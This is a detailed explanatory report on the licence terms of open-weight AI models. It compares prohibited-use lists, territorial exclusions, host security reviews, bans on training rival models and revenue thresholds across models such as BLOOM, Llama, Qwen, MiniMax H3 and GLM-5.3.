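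Naming rules combine less easily, because only one word can come first. If another developer adopted Meta's rule for its own models, no name for a merge of that developer's model with Llama could satisfy both licences. The rule on outputs already creates a practical problem, because people share training datasets, and someone who trains a model on a dataset partly generated by Llama may not know that the model's name is supposed to begin with "Llama".

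Display clauses also conflict with what open-source developers expect from a licence. They are used to keeping notices, but those can sit in a file that no customer opens. Moonshot's clause governs part of a product's interface, and applies only once the product has succeeded. Willison considers the Kimi K2 licence incompatible with the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. One participant in the M2.7 discussion argued that a fully open licence should require essentially no attribution. That goes too far, since even the MIT licence requires people to keep the notices.

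Both Chinese developers have made some concessions on wording but kept their display clauses. Lee agreed that MiniMax should not have called the M2.7 licence a "modified MIT license" and changed the description. Moonshot also dropped the phrase for Kimi K3, and Willison credits it with consistently calling that model "open weight" instead of open source.

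## Lists of prohibited uses

Use restrictions usually have four parts: a list of forbidden uses, a clause that makes the list binding, a clause that passes the restrictions on to derivatives, and a remedy for breaches, normally termination of the licence.

### How the parts fit together

One of the most widely copied lists is in the licence for Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in August 2022. The licence, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), has the list in an appendix with eleven entries. Users agree not to break any applicable law, exploit minors, spread verifiably false information to harm others, harass people or provide medical advice, among other things.

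Clause 5 makes the list binding on anyone who uses the model or a derivative. Clause 4 requires anyone who shares the model to include the same restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in whatever agreement governs the next person's use, and to give recipients a copy of the licence.

Broad definitions extend the scope of these clauses. "Distribution" includes running the model as a hosted service, so a company that sells access through an API must require its customers to follow the list, which MIT and Apache 2.0 would not require. "Derivatives" include a new model trained on the original's outputs to perform similarly, even if it contains none of the original weights.

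The licence's weakest part is its remedy for violations. The licence grant is "irrevocable" and there is no general termination clause. The licensor instead reserves the right to restrict use that violates the licence, "remotely or otherwise", and users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. But BigCode's *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*, an explanation of a similar licence for code-writing models, acknowledges that the models have no built-in mechanism for remote restriction, which is possible only where a host can revoke an API key. The licensor could still argue that the grant, which is "subject to" the licence's terms, never covered the forbidden use.

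### The proposal behind the licences

The idea of listing prohibited uses in a model's licence came from researchers and a lawyer who wanted a middle way between publishing a model without conditions and withholding it. Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, argued that companies' ethical guidelines were unenforceable and that legislation came too slowly. Withholding a model, as OpenAI did at first with the full version of GPT-2, kept it from researchers as well as from people who might misuse it. Licences already existed, and a developer who knew a model's weaknesses could use one to prohibit the applications that worried them.

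The group expected corporate lawyers to provide much of the deterrent effect. Large organisations review licences before adopting software, so they would tend to obey a restriction to avoid litigation, even if the developer was not monitoring them. This is plausible for a bank or a hospital, but legal review does not deter an anonymous harasser.

Contractor and colleagues drafted sample clauses from two kinds of material, one of which was a set of ethical principles, the Montreal Declaration. They turned its statement that people should know when an AI system affected a decision about them into a duty to tell them. Another clause forbade using the technology to distribute "untrustworthy information, lies or propaganda".

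The second was technical documentation. IBM had published a factsheet for a weather forecasting model that was trained on data from the northeastern United States and performed very poorly elsewhere, so the sample clause banned using it for forecasts outside that region. An image captioning model always produced a caption, even for objects that weren't in its training data, and the clause for that model banned using it to describe scenes to visually impaired people.

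Breaches of the weather clause are much easier to identify than breaches of the propaganda clause. The group was aware of this problem and cited the licence for JSON, a data format, which requires that the software "shall be used for Good, not Evil", a condition most users can persuade themselves they meet.

Contractor and colleagues also wrote a sample licence, adapted from Apache 2.0, with much harsher remedies than the licences that followed. If a user breached it, the licensor could end the agreement, disable the software through pre-installed instructions, demand the destruction of every copy and publicise the violation on its website for a year. They admitted that an independent developer would struggle to enforce any of this against a large corporation, and that unenforced licences could become another form of "ethics washing". They suggested public lists of violations and free legal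 help.

BLOOM, a multilingual language model from the BigScience research collaboration, applied the proposal on a large scale. Its licence, dated 19 May 2022, lists thirteen restrictions, some based on the model's known limitations (BigScience, 2022). Stable Diffusion's licence, adapted from BLOOM's, followed three months later. It omitted the ban on impersonation and the requirement to disclose that text is machine-generated.

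Users were allowed to redistribute BLOOM but kept asking whether they could. The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* explains that the group therefore introduced the name "OpenRAIL" for licences that allow free reuse and redistribution, to distinguish them from RAILs that allow only research. The "M" means that the licence covers a model.

### How restrictions pass to derivatives

BigCode, the project behind the code-writing models, gives the example of a company that fine-tunes one of them and sells the result as a coding assistant. The assistant counts as a derivative, so its terms of use must include the restrictions. The company can otherwise choose its own licence, charge for the product and keep its changes secret. OpenRAIL therefore differs from "copyleft" software licences such as the GPL, which require derivatives to stay under the same licence.

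The requirement can still lead drafters to include a list they would not otherwise have chosen. The Freedom of Development Project added a section of prohibited uses to a variant of its own licence, the *Fair AI Public License 1.0-SD*, solely to make it compatible with Stable Diffusion. The project warns that this section stops the variant from being a free software licence, and recommends the variant only for Stable Diffusion derivatives.

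A restriction prompted by one model's weakness also remains in force after the weakness is fixed. BLOOM was a poor source of medical advice in 2022. If a hospital fine-tunes it into something much better, the ban on medical advice still applies to the derivative.

It is unclear who must enforce the restrictions when a model passes from one company to another. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, points out that a company that shares the model must make the restrictions enforceable, but may not have to enforce them. If BigScience released a model, another company improved it, and someone used the improved version to harass a person online, Mitchell could not tell from the licence whether the victim or BigScience could sue the harasser, or whether the company in the middle had to. He thought a stronger licence would require companies to enforce their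 terms and report suspected violations, and would let people harmed by misuse sue. The RAIL Initiative leaves enforcement to the licensor's discretion.

BigCode changed several of these terms in the first full version of its licence. It made compliance with the list an express condition of permission to use the model and removed the word "irrevocable" from the grant. Both changes make it easier to argue that a violator has no licence. But BigCode also loosened the pass-on clause, so a company may substitute a "similar set of restrictions" that serves the same purpose. This helps companies that have their own terms of use, but a list that several companies have reworded in turn may differ considerably from the original.

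Hosting companies often pass on the terms by linking to them. Databricks, which offers many developers' models on its platform, publishes a table of the models' licences and acceptable use policies and tells customers they are responsible for complying.

### Llama's acceptable use policy

Meta keeps its list of prohibited uses in a separate policy. The Llama 4 licence requires users to follow this policy and incorporates it "by reference", which makes it part of the agreement. If a user breaches any term, Meta may terminate the licence, and the user must then delete the model and stop using it, according to the clause reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms.

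Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* has five groups of prohibitions:

1. Breaking the law or violating other people's rights, which includes harassment, malware and practising a profession without a licence.
2. Activities that present a risk of death or bodily harm.
3. Intentionally deceiving people, for example with disinformation, spam or fake reviews.
4. Failing to tell end users about known dangers of the system.
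5. Interacting with tools designed to produce unlawful content or do harm.

Users also promise not to "allow others to use" Llama for these purposes. The policy includes a web address for its most recent copy, but no statement of whether a later change would bind someone who has already downloaded the model.

The second group contains the military clause, which covers "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" and anything subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US rules on arms exports. Neither BLOOM's list nor Stable Diffusion's mentions the military. Meta's wording is ambiguous because the heading covers only activities that could kill or injure someone, while the entry beneath it covers "military" use without qualification. It is therefore unclear whether an army could use Llama to answer questions about holiday pay.

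In November 2024 Meta made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. It also extended access to the other countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom), according to *Meta Expands Llama AI Access to U.S. Government and Defense Partners*. *Meta is letting the US military use its Llama AI model* lists Lockheed Martin, Amazon Web Services and Oracle among the partners, and describes Oracle's work on aircraft maintenance documents, which help technicians diagnose faults.

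The Llama 4 policy, which Meta published the following year, repeats the ban but omits the exception. A contractor who reads only the policy would conclude that military work is forbidden to everyone. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta invites researchers, government agencies and others who have a prohibited use in mind to write in, and promises to consider requests case by case. In practice, the ban lets Meta decide who does military work with Llama. It offers little reassurance to someone who objects to that work on principle, because Meta can waive it for any customer and has published no criteria for doing so.

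The same FAQ uses examples to clarify the policy's ban on using Llama to operate critical infrastructure. An electricity company may not use Llama to manage a city's grid, but it may use Llama for work unrelated to operating the grid, even if a government has registered the company as an operator of critical infrastructure.

Other developers have borrowed Meta's list. The *Bode Acceptable Use Policy* repeats much of it, including the reference to US arms export rules, with the model's name changed. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta released the open-weight model Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 in August 2026. Llama's policy therefore does not govern it.

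| Licence | How the list binds | What must pass on | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor and colleagues' specimen | The user agrees to it by using the software | A complete copy of the licence | Termination, destruction of copies, public notice |
| Stable Diffusion | A clause in the licence forbids the listed uses | The same restrictions, in any later agreement | Remote restriction, with no general right to terminate |
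| BigCode OpenRAIL-M v1 | Compliance is a condition of the licence | The same or similar restrictions | Remote restriction, and an argument that the licence no longer applies |
| Llama 4 | The licence incorporates a separate policy | A copy of the licence | Termination and deletion |

### The older Gemma terms

Google's older terms for Gemma, its family of open-weight models, also relied on a separate prohibited use policy. Chae and colleagues, who compared such policies, report that Google could restrict use of the model in response to a violation. Google releases newer Gemma models under a different licence.

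Google's right to restrict use of Gemma after release created a business risk, even though Google could not delete anyone's copy. A firm might build a product on Gemma, believing it complied with the terms, and receive an objection from Google after launch. A hosting company might withdraw the model at Google's request without waiting for a court ruling.

Gemma's policy also focused more on what the model produced than on what the user did with it. BLOOM's licence forbids harassing people, while Gemma's policy forbade generating content that "may harm or promote the harm of individuals or a group", such as content that facilitates bullying, as quoted in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025). A moderation team that generated sample insults to test its filter would not be harassing anyone, but it might have breached Gemma's terms.

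### Hard cases

Consider a hospital that wants a model to read patients' symptoms and suggest who needs to be seen first. A nurse checks each suggestion and makes the decision. Whether the hospital may do this depends on the wording of the medical clause:

| Source of the clause | What it forbids | The triage tool |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Providing medical advice and interpreting medical results | Probably forbidden |
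| BigCode OpenRAIL-M v1 | Advice intended to substitute for a professional's | Probably allowed, since the nurse decides |
| RAIL licence generator | Advice or clinical decisions by an unaccredited system, with exceptions for supervised research and for certified use under medical oversight | Depends on accreditation or certification |
| Llama 4 | Unlicensed practice of a health profession | Probably allowed if licensed staff are responsible |

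The hospital could argue that BLOOM's ban does not apply because an order of priority is not "advice", or because the advice goes to a nurse, not a patient. But the licence does not define "medical advice" or "medical results interpretation" and makes no exception for use under professional supervision, so a cautious hospital lawyer would turn the project down.

A researcher who generates disinformation to train a detector has a better case under BLOOM's licence, which forbids verifiably false information only when the purpose is to harm others. Llama's policy is less clear. Its ban on creating disinformation appears under a heading about intentional deception, but Meta's FAQ defines disinformation as false or misleading information that "is intended to (or does)" deceive. Text that stays inside a laboratory deceives nobody, but it may well deceive volunteers if the researcher shows it to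 them to test whether they believe it.

The generator's standard clause forbids creating verifiably false information "for economic gain or to intentionally deceive the public". This doesn't cover a university that creates such information to train a free detector. Read literally, it does cover a company that does so to train a detector for sale, even though the detector fights the harm the clause is meant to prevent.

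Soon after BLOOM's release, a researcher in linguistic steganography objected to the license's duty to disclose that text is machine-generated. The objection appeared in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a discussion thread opened by BigScience's yjernite. Linguistic steganography hides a secret message inside ordinary-looking text and can help people get around censorship. A disclaimer would draw attention to the text and defeat the purpose. The researcher feared that the clause could threaten the whole field if other developers adopted it. A BigScience member replied that the group would discuss the issue, but the thread records no decision. BigCode later limited its version of the duty to material placed "in any public context", which would exempt most laboratory work but not a message posted on social media.

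Steganography also shows why it is hard to ban all illegal uses. The programmer may live in a country where the tool is lawful, while the reader lives in one where it is a crime. BLOOM's licence forbids any use that violates "any applicable national, federal, state, local or international law", but does not name a governing law or specify which country's law applies. If the reader's law applies, a reader who uses the tool to evade censorship breaches the licence as well as the censorship law. A lawful use can also become a breach if the law changes.

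Llama's policy may prohibit uses that are legal locally. Its list of prohibited uses related to death and bodily harm includes "illegal drugs and regulated/controlled substances". Read literally, this entry could cover a licensed cannabis shop in Canada, or even a pharmacy, that uses a Llama chatbot to answer customers' questions, because the products they sell are legal but regulated.

Broad wording can prohibit uses that help the people a clause was meant to protect. BLOOM's list forbids generating information for use in "immigration or asylum processes". The examples that follow involve predicting whether someone will commit a crime or fraud, which suggests the drafters were worried about government surveillance. But a charity that uses BLOOM to translate a refugee's statement for an asylum hearing is also generating information for an asylum process. BigCode narrowed this entry to fully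 automated decisions, which would allow the charity's translation.

BigCode acknowledges that restrictions can be so generic that nobody knows what they mean, or so specific that they miss harmful uses. Its narrow medical clause, for example, would allow a dangerous tool whose seller insists that it does not replace a doctor.

### What an unsure user can do

The RAIL Initiative tells people whose harmless use falls under a restriction to ask the licensor for permission. For a Llama model, that means writing to Meta. BLOOM's licensor is "the participants of BigScience", a large collaboration, and the licence does not identify anyone who can grant an exception on their behalf.

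Companies also try to settle borderline cases themselves. The *BigScience RAIL Guide* from SK Telecom, a Korean telecoms company, says that a chatbot offering students career and psychological counselling borders on medical advice and needs an expert review. The guide also considers a tool that screens job applicants but leaves the final decision to a person. It says the answer depends on how the company uses the tool, and refers the question to the office that handles open-source software.

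Users can rarely look up how a developer has interpreted its own list. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reviewed ten leading developers' policies in 2023, including those for closed models. All ten published their restrictions, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, and only two gave users a justification when enforcing them. Without published decisions, a careful hospital may give up a useful project while a less careful one goes ahead with the same tool.

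### Why a use policy sits badly with Apache 2.0

Alibaba releases most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and also publishes a usage policy for Qwen on its website. Chae and colleagues cite Qwen as an example of how a usage policy can conflict with a standard licence.

If Alibaba complained that a company had downloaded a Qwen model and used it for something the policy forbids, the company could reply that it had met every condition of Apache 2.0, which contains no use restrictions and does not refer to the policy.

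Alibaba would then have to show that the policy was a separate contract, which normally requires the user to have agreed to it or at least had fair notice of it. Chae and colleagues note that US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, and that Qwen's model cards don't mention the policy at all. Someone could download and run the model without learning that the policy exists. The policy's sanctions, such as warnings and removal, would also be easier to apply to customers of a hosted service than to people who have the weights.

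A click-through gate would not give every user notice of the prohibited uses, because people can get copies without passing through it, as with Apertus 1.5. A developer also cannot add a list of prohibited uses to the licence and still call the licence open source, because the Open Source Initiative's definition forbids discrimination against fields of endeavour.

A use policy may still be useful if it can't be enforced. Chae and colleagues accept that policies can set shared standards of conduct, and that a hosting site can remove models linked to repeated misuse. A company may also follow a policy to protect its reputation. But an unenforceable policy is a request, and a developer who presents it as binding misleads the careful users who read it.

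Chae and colleagues' solution is to redraft Apache 2.0, attaching the acceptable use policy as an exhibit and adding a section that overrides the broad grant of permissions. A user in material breach can lose the licence immediately and must then stop using and distributing the model. Because the list of prohibited uses is in the same document as the permissions, each new recipient gets both, and the developer can't change the list by editing a web page.

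Chae and colleagues adopt Meta's Llama 4 policy as the exhibit. This saves drafting work but carries over the policy's ambiguities, along with its military ban and the US arms export rules, which would be an odd choice for a developer in, say, Brazil. The redraft also keeps the word "irrevocable" in the grant, though the new section is meant to override it.

### Standard clauses

If every developer writes its own list, a company that uses ten models may have to interpret ten slightly different bans on harassment. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* that this variety confuses users and dilutes the licences' impact, and that clauses should therefore be standardized. They drew on interviews, a comparison of clauses and data on adoption, and also thought some fields, such as medicine, needed their own wording.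 The RAIL Initiative has worked with the standards body IEEE on a common standard, according to its *From RAIL to Open RAIL*.

In response, the group launched the RAIL licence generator, a web form, in March 2024. The user chooses whether to allow open, proprietary or research-only use, then selects whether the licence covers a model, source code, an application or a combination. The form inserts ten mandatory clauses and offers fifteen optional ones. Each finished licence gets a unique identifier and a record of the template version, so others can check where its wording came from.

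By May 2025, people had used the generator to make 308 licences, not counting those with no name or with "test" in the name. Research-only licences were the most popular type. More than half of the licences covered models and nearly half covered source code. Some of the licences may never have accompanied a released model.

Every licence includes the mandatory clauses, so only the optional ones show what users wanted. The most popular, a ban on intentionally misleading people, appeared in 25 percent of licences, followed by bans on defamation and harassment at 24 percent and breaking the law at 23 percent. The least popular, a ban on activities that risk death or bodily harm, appeared in 13 percent. McDuff and colleagues suggest that users found it harder to imagine a text generator causing physical injury. The percentages add up to an average of slightly under three optional clauses per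 licence, so most users seem to have been content with the standard list and a few additions.

That list goes beyond a minimum. It bans weaponry and warfare, which BLOOM's licence did not mention, and use in the administration of justice or asylum processes, which would cover the charity translating a refugee's statement. Developers who disagree with a mandatory clause cannot remove it in the generator and have to write their own licence, which the tool was supposed to prevent. Standard wording would still help users, because if a court or licensor ever explained what "medical advice" covers, the explanation would apply to every model with the same clause.

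## Excluded countries, security reviews and bans on training rival models

Some licences exclude whole countries, so a company in one of them has no right to run the model even if it avoids every use the developer prohibits. Other terms require the largest hosting companies to pass a security review, or forbid users from training another model on the outputs.

### Excluded countries

In September 2024, Meta excluded the European Union from the multimodal Llama 3.2 models, which accept images as well as text. Two months earlier, it had complained publicly that European regulation was unpredictable. Meta's acceptable use policy grants no rights in these models to individuals domiciled in the EU or to companies whose principal place of business is there. The smaller text-only models have no such limit. Meta repeated the clause for Llama 4, where it covers all the released models because they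 all accept images. Both policies exempt end users of a product that contains the model, so someone in Munich may use an American company's Llama app.

Tencent's licence for HunyuanVideo, a video generator released in December 2024, doesn't apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea, and it forbids using the model's outputs there too. An American firm's Berlin office therefore may not run HunyuanVideo. It may run Llama 4, because that model's restriction depends on the firm's principal place of business, which is in the United States.

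MiniMax added the United States to the list of excluded countries with H3, a video model whose weights it released on 3 August 2026. The licence's definition of "Excluded Territories" names the EU, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the United States, according to the copy Shinku posted in the Hugging Face discussion *People in the United States of America can't use this model*.

H3's exclusion also covers outputs. Atlas Cloud, which sells hosted access to the model, quotes a clause in its guide *MiniMax H3 Commercial Use License* that prohibits using or displaying H3's "Outputs or results outside the Applicable Territory". An agency in Singapore may make an advertisement with its own copy of H3 but may not show it in Berlin. Read literally, the clause also covers a researcher in Singapore who posts sample clips on a public website, since people in all four excluded territories can watch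 them. One user asked MiniMax whether researchers in excluded territories needed a formal licence just to post outputs, but the reply dealt only with the web address of the application form.

| Model | Excluded territory | What decides it | Outputs in that territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 multimodal models, Llama 4 | EU | The licensee's home or principal place of business | No separate ban, and end users are exempt |
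| HunyuanVideo | EU, UK, South Korea | Where the use takes place | Forbidden |
| MiniMax H3 | EU, UK, South Korea, US | Where the use takes place | Forbidden |

### Why MiniMax excluded four markets

MiniMax says it excluded the United States because of a lawsuit that Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery filed against it in California in September 2025. According to 박 (2026), in *中 미니맥스, 최신 영상 AI 모델 'H3' 韓·美·EU 사용 제한*, the studios allege that MiniMax trained on their works without permission and let users generate characters from Marvel and Star Wars. A judge refused to dismiss the case in May 2026, so it was still proceeding when MiniMax released H3.

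*Any License Question Ask here!*, MiniMax's question-and-answer page on Hugging Face, attributes the exclusion of the other three territories to unsettled regulation of AI-generated video, particularly of people's likenesses. It says that enforcement of the EU's AI Act has begun while the practical requirements for such models are still changing. MiniMax says it chose to release the weights with territorial limits and review those limits later, rather than wait for every jurisdiction to settle its rules.

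MiniMax still sells access to H3 through its API everywhere, including the four excluded territories. Its reason is that it can filter content and block misuse involving minors only on its own servers. This is a reasonable distinction, and the exclusion may help MiniMax argue that it never licensed the weights for use in the United States. But the exclusion does little to keep the weights out of the country, because MiniMax published them on Hugging Face, an American company's website. A commenter pointed out that nothing stops people in the excluded countries from downloading them.

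MiniMax's exceptions also raise doubts about how much checking it does. Organisations in excluded territories can apply for a licence, and MiniMax says it reviews each deployment and confirms that suitable safeguards are in place. But MiniMax's Ryan Lee told one user that "apply will auto get access". Automatic approval can't include a review of safeguards, though it can record the applicant's promise to have them, which may be what MiniMax needs legally. The form also requires a company's legal name, which is a problem for hobbyists who don't have a company.

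Large American companies seem able to get permission. 江 (2026) reports in *英伟达团队下场！国产视频模型开源，硅谷公司上门谈授权* that a team linked to Nvidia built a tool on H3 that regenerates video at higher resolution, and that the project involved authorisation from MiniMax. The American video company Pika built its own version of H3 at about the same time.

MiniMax describes the exclusions as "not yet" instead of "not ever". But in November it released an image model, H3-Image, whose licence excludes the same four territories, according to EconoTimes' *MiniMax H3-Image License Restricts Use Across Four Markets* (2026). That weakens the part of MiniMax's explanation that treats video as a special case. The copyright concern applies more easily to images, since a still picture of a Disney character can infringe too.

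### GLM-5.3's security review

The Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released the weights of its language model GLM-5.3 on 25 August 2026. It had used the MIT licence for GLM-5.2. The new licence keeps almost all of the MIT text and adds one condition, which Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, reproduce in full. It applies to a licensee when two things are true:

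1. The licensee or one of its affiliates runs a model-as-a-service business.
2. The licensee and its affiliates together earn more than $10 billion over any consecutive 12 months.

Such a company must pass Z.ai's security review before it uses the model or a derivative "for any commercial purpose". Z.ai decides the scope and method of the review and is required only to do so reasonably.

noze's *GLM-5.3*, an Italian technology firm's reading of the licence file, explains who counts as a host. The business must give third parties access to inference (running the model) or fine-tuning, with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. A company does not count if it builds the model into particular features of an end-user product, or merely relays requests to a model that someone else hosts.

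As worded, the condition covers companies that run any model-as-a-service business, even if they don't host GLM-5.3. Amazon sells access to many developers' models, so it would need to pass the review even to use GLM-5.3 commercially inside the company. A carmaker with no hosting business would not need the review, even if its revenue were ten times the threshold.

Smaller hosts have a different problem, because the licence doesn't define "affiliates". Suppose a large corporation owns 30 percent of a hosting start-up. The start-up can't tell from the English text whether it must add the corporation's revenue to its own. Brand and Lambert note that the Chinese version uses a term that Chinese law defines, but this helps only if the Chinese version governs.

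Z.ai had a real security concern about GLM-5.3. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up the later stages of training. The model scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, up from GLM-5.2's 24.4 percent. It scored well below Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 (78.0 percent) but was slightly better at finding flaws, as Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters.

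Z.ai held the weights back after the launch on 14 August while vetted security partners evaluated the model. Three days into that period, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such cybersecurity skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The article also gives reason for caution about this warning, because Kimi K3, a comparable open-weight model, never executed arbitrary code, the most severe outcome, on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks in a joint test by the American and British AI safety institutes.

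Reviewing large hosts could improve security. A big cloud company gives a huge number of customers access to a model, and Z.ai could ask how it screens accounts and detects attacks. But group revenue is a poor measure of risk, because a criminal would be better off using a small host with no monitoring, which the licence allows to operate without review. A criminal with enough hardware could also download the model and run it without a host. noze counted more than 94,000 downloads of the main version by 2 September.

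The commercial reading fits the choice of companies better. The threshold covers the few cloud businesses that could earn the most by hosting GLM-5.3 in competition with Z.ai's API. Other Chinese developers were already seeking money from these cloud businesses. 虎嗅网's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) relays a report that Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google and wanted up to 30 percent of their revenue from services based on Kimi K3. Because Z.ai can set the terms of a review, it could open similar talks.

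However, the clause mentions no fee, and a developer that mainly wanted money from hosts would probably have set a much lower threshold. Cloudflare, whose revenue is far below $10 billion, already lists GLM-5.3 on its hosting service (Laurent, 2026, *GLM-5.3 vs GLM-5.3-Flash*). Z.ai may have wanted some influence over the biggest clouds without having decided how to use it. The clause does very little to protect against cyberattacks.

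### Bans on training rival models

Meta's July 2023 licence for Llama 2 forbade using the model or its outputs to improve any large language model other than Llama 2 and its derivatives. A company could use Llama 2's answers to fine-tune Llama 2, but not to train a small model of its own design. Llama 3's licence kept the ban, but Llama 3.1's replaced it in July 2024 with the naming rule for models trained on Llama's outputs.

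Alibaba made a similar change. Its 2023 licence for Qwen banned using the outputs to improve other large language models. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen License Agreement 2024* (2024), which came with Qwen2.5-72B, allows this, but a developer who distributes the new model or makes it available must prominently display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" in the model's documentation. This requirement probably doesn't apply to a bank that trains a model for its own staff.

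Alibaba's condition is easier to meet than Meta's rule because it requires a line in the documentation and doesn't restrict the product's name. But it covers any use of Qwen to "create, train, fine-tune, or improve" another model, so a team that only used Qwen to remove bad examples from its training data would seem to need the label as well.

DeepSeek's custom licence for V3, from December 2024, let people train other models on V3's outputs. But it treated a model trained to imitate V3 as a derivative, so the licence's use restrictions also applied to that model, much as they do under Stable Diffusion's licence. A month later DeepSeek released R1 under MIT and expressly allowed this kind of training. Brand and Lambert credit the move with leading many Chinese developers to adopt MIT or Apache 2.0 during 2025.

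Some newer licences keep the ban. According to Atlas Cloud, H3's licence forbids using the model or its outputs to improve any other AI model, which is broader than Llama 2's ban because it isn't limited to language models. On a plain reading, it would forbid developers to train a detector of AI-generated video on H3 clips, even though the detector wouldn't compete with H3 and would help counter the misuse that worries regulators.

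### Outputs and weights

A ban on training with a model's outputs differs from a ban on copying its weights because it covers distillation, in which someone sends the model many prompts, saves the answers and trains a second model to produce similar ones. Unlike a copy of the developer's weights file, the second model contains none of the first model's weights and may have a different size and architecture.

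If weights have legal protection, the developer can object to anyone who copies them without permission, including someone who downloaded them from a torrent site. Outputs are harder to control because developers often disclaim ownership of them. MiniMax's licence for H3 disclaims ownership of outputs but still restricts how users may use them, so the restriction depends mainly on the user's promise to comply. If a user posts H3 clips online and another company trains on them, that company has made no such promise to MiniMax.

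Training on a model's outputs is also harder to prove than copying its weights. An investigator with both sets of weights can compare them directly. If two models only write alike, one may have been trained on the other's outputs, or both may have been trained on the same web pages, including some that the earlier model generated.

### A Berlin company and an American cloud service

Suppose a company in Berlin wants to use one of these models through an API run by a cloud company in the United States.

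| Model | May the American host run it under the public licence? | May the Berlin company use the service? | May the Berlin company run its own copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Yes | Yes, as an end user | No |
| HunyuanVideo | Yes | No, because it would use the outputs in the EU | No |
| MiniMax H3 | No, it needs a separate licence | Only if the host's separate licence covers it | Only with a separate licence |
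| GLM-5.3 | Yes, but a very large host must first pass the review | Yes | Yes |

The Llama answer is less certain if the Berlin company builds its own app on the service and sells it. The company is then more of a developer than an end user, and the exemption mentions only end users. It could argue that it never copies the weights, so it doesn't need the rights that Meta withholds, but that argument fails if it downloads a fine-tuned version to its own server.

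With H3, the Berlin company's right to use outputs commercially depends on the host's agreement with MiniMax. Comfy's *MiniMax commercial licensing* (2026) tells customers of its cloud service that their subscriptions include commercial rights to what they generate. Comfy is the official reseller of MiniMax's commercial licences, which it offers worldwide, so a Berlin customer has good reason to rely on that statement. A host that only downloaded the weights from Hugging Face has no such rights to pass on. The Berlin company should ask for written confirmation that the host has a licence from MiniMax and that it covers the use of outputs in Germany.

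It could also buy access from MiniMax directly. Atlas Cloud reports that MiniMax's API terms include a conditional promise to defend customers against patent and copyright claims, but not against claims about trademarks or people's likenesses. The public licence for the weights instead requires the user to defend MiniMax.

The answer changes again if the Berlin company rents a bare server in Virginia and installs H3 itself. It is then running its own copy in one excluded territory and using the results in another, while the cloud company supplies only the hardware. Comfy sells a separate licence to customers who run the model themselves, at a fixed monthly price for teams of up to ten users.

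## Revenue thresholds, user caps and non-commercial terms

Many developers let students, hobbyists and small firms use a model for free but want larger businesses to ask first. The strictest licences allow only non-commercial use. Slightly looser ones allow commercial use but require any business, however small, to get the developer's permission. Others require permission only from companies above a certain size or in a particular line of business. The loosest only require a business to tell the developer that it is using the model.

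How a licence defines revenue matters more than the threshold figure. The licences for Mistral's Devstral 2, MiniMax M3 and Kimi K3 all set a $20 million threshold. For Devstral 2, it applies to a whole company's revenue in one month. For MiniMax M3, it applies to a year's revenue from particular products, and for Kimi K3, to a corporate group's revenue over any 12 months.

### Non-commercial use and prior permission

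Meta allowed only research use of its first LLaMA models but opened Llama 2 to most businesses five months later, according to SK Telecom's *Llama 2 Community License Guide*. 周一笑 (2026) writes on 虎嗅网, a Chinese news site, that Z.ai similarly limited the first version of its ChatGLM-6B model to non-commercial research, then let companies use ChatGLM2 and ChatGLM3 commercially for free after registering.

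MiniMax went back to strict terms with M2.7 in April 2026. Its "Non-Commercial License" prohibits any commercial use without prior written authorisation and gives an email address for requests (MiniMax, 2026). There is no revenue floor, so a freelancer with one paying customer needs the same authorisation as a bank. Ryan Lee of MiniMax wrote that businesses would not necessarily have to pay. But the licence sets no criteria, price or deadline for a reply, so a business cannot tell in advance whether it will get permission or how much it would have to pay.

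MiniMax defines commercial use by the user's main purpose, in wording that closely follows Creative Commons' non-commercial licences. A company can therefore run a non-commercial experiment, and a university that sells a service is a commercial user.

In the M2.7 discussion on Hugging Face, one user imagined a programmer who uses the model at the weekend to fix a graphics driver and contributes the fix to Linux, which companies then run on their commercial servers. The user concluded that Linux would contain "illegal code". This overstated the problem, because the programmer's main aim was a working driver, and the licence has no clause on what people may do with the model's outputs.

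MiniMax seems to have tried to reassure such users. A later version of the text has a list of free uses that isn't in the version a user pasted into the discussion. The list covers non-commercial research or teaching, and personal use, including running the model at home to write code and develop applications. It still doesn't settle whether a programmer may build an application at home and then sell it.

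M2.7's licence has no exemption for a company's internal use. Its examples of commercial use include using an API to support a business's "operations", so a shop that plans its stock with M2.7 needs authorisation even if no customer sees the model.

### Devstral 2's limit on company size

Mistral released Devstral 2, a coding model, in December 2025. Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) gives a company no rights if its "global consolidated monthly revenue" exceeded $20 million in the preceding month, regardless of what the company does with the model. VentureBeat points out that a company above the limit can't use the model even internally without a commercial licence, which Mistral may refuse. Such a company can instead use Devstral 2 on Mistral's hosted service.

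For a large company, the Devstral 2 licence is stricter than the M2.7 licence, which allows non-commercial experiments. A large supermarket chain, for example, is not allowed even to try Devstral 2 on one of its own machines. It can't use someone else's fine-tuned version either, because the limit covers derivatives from any source.

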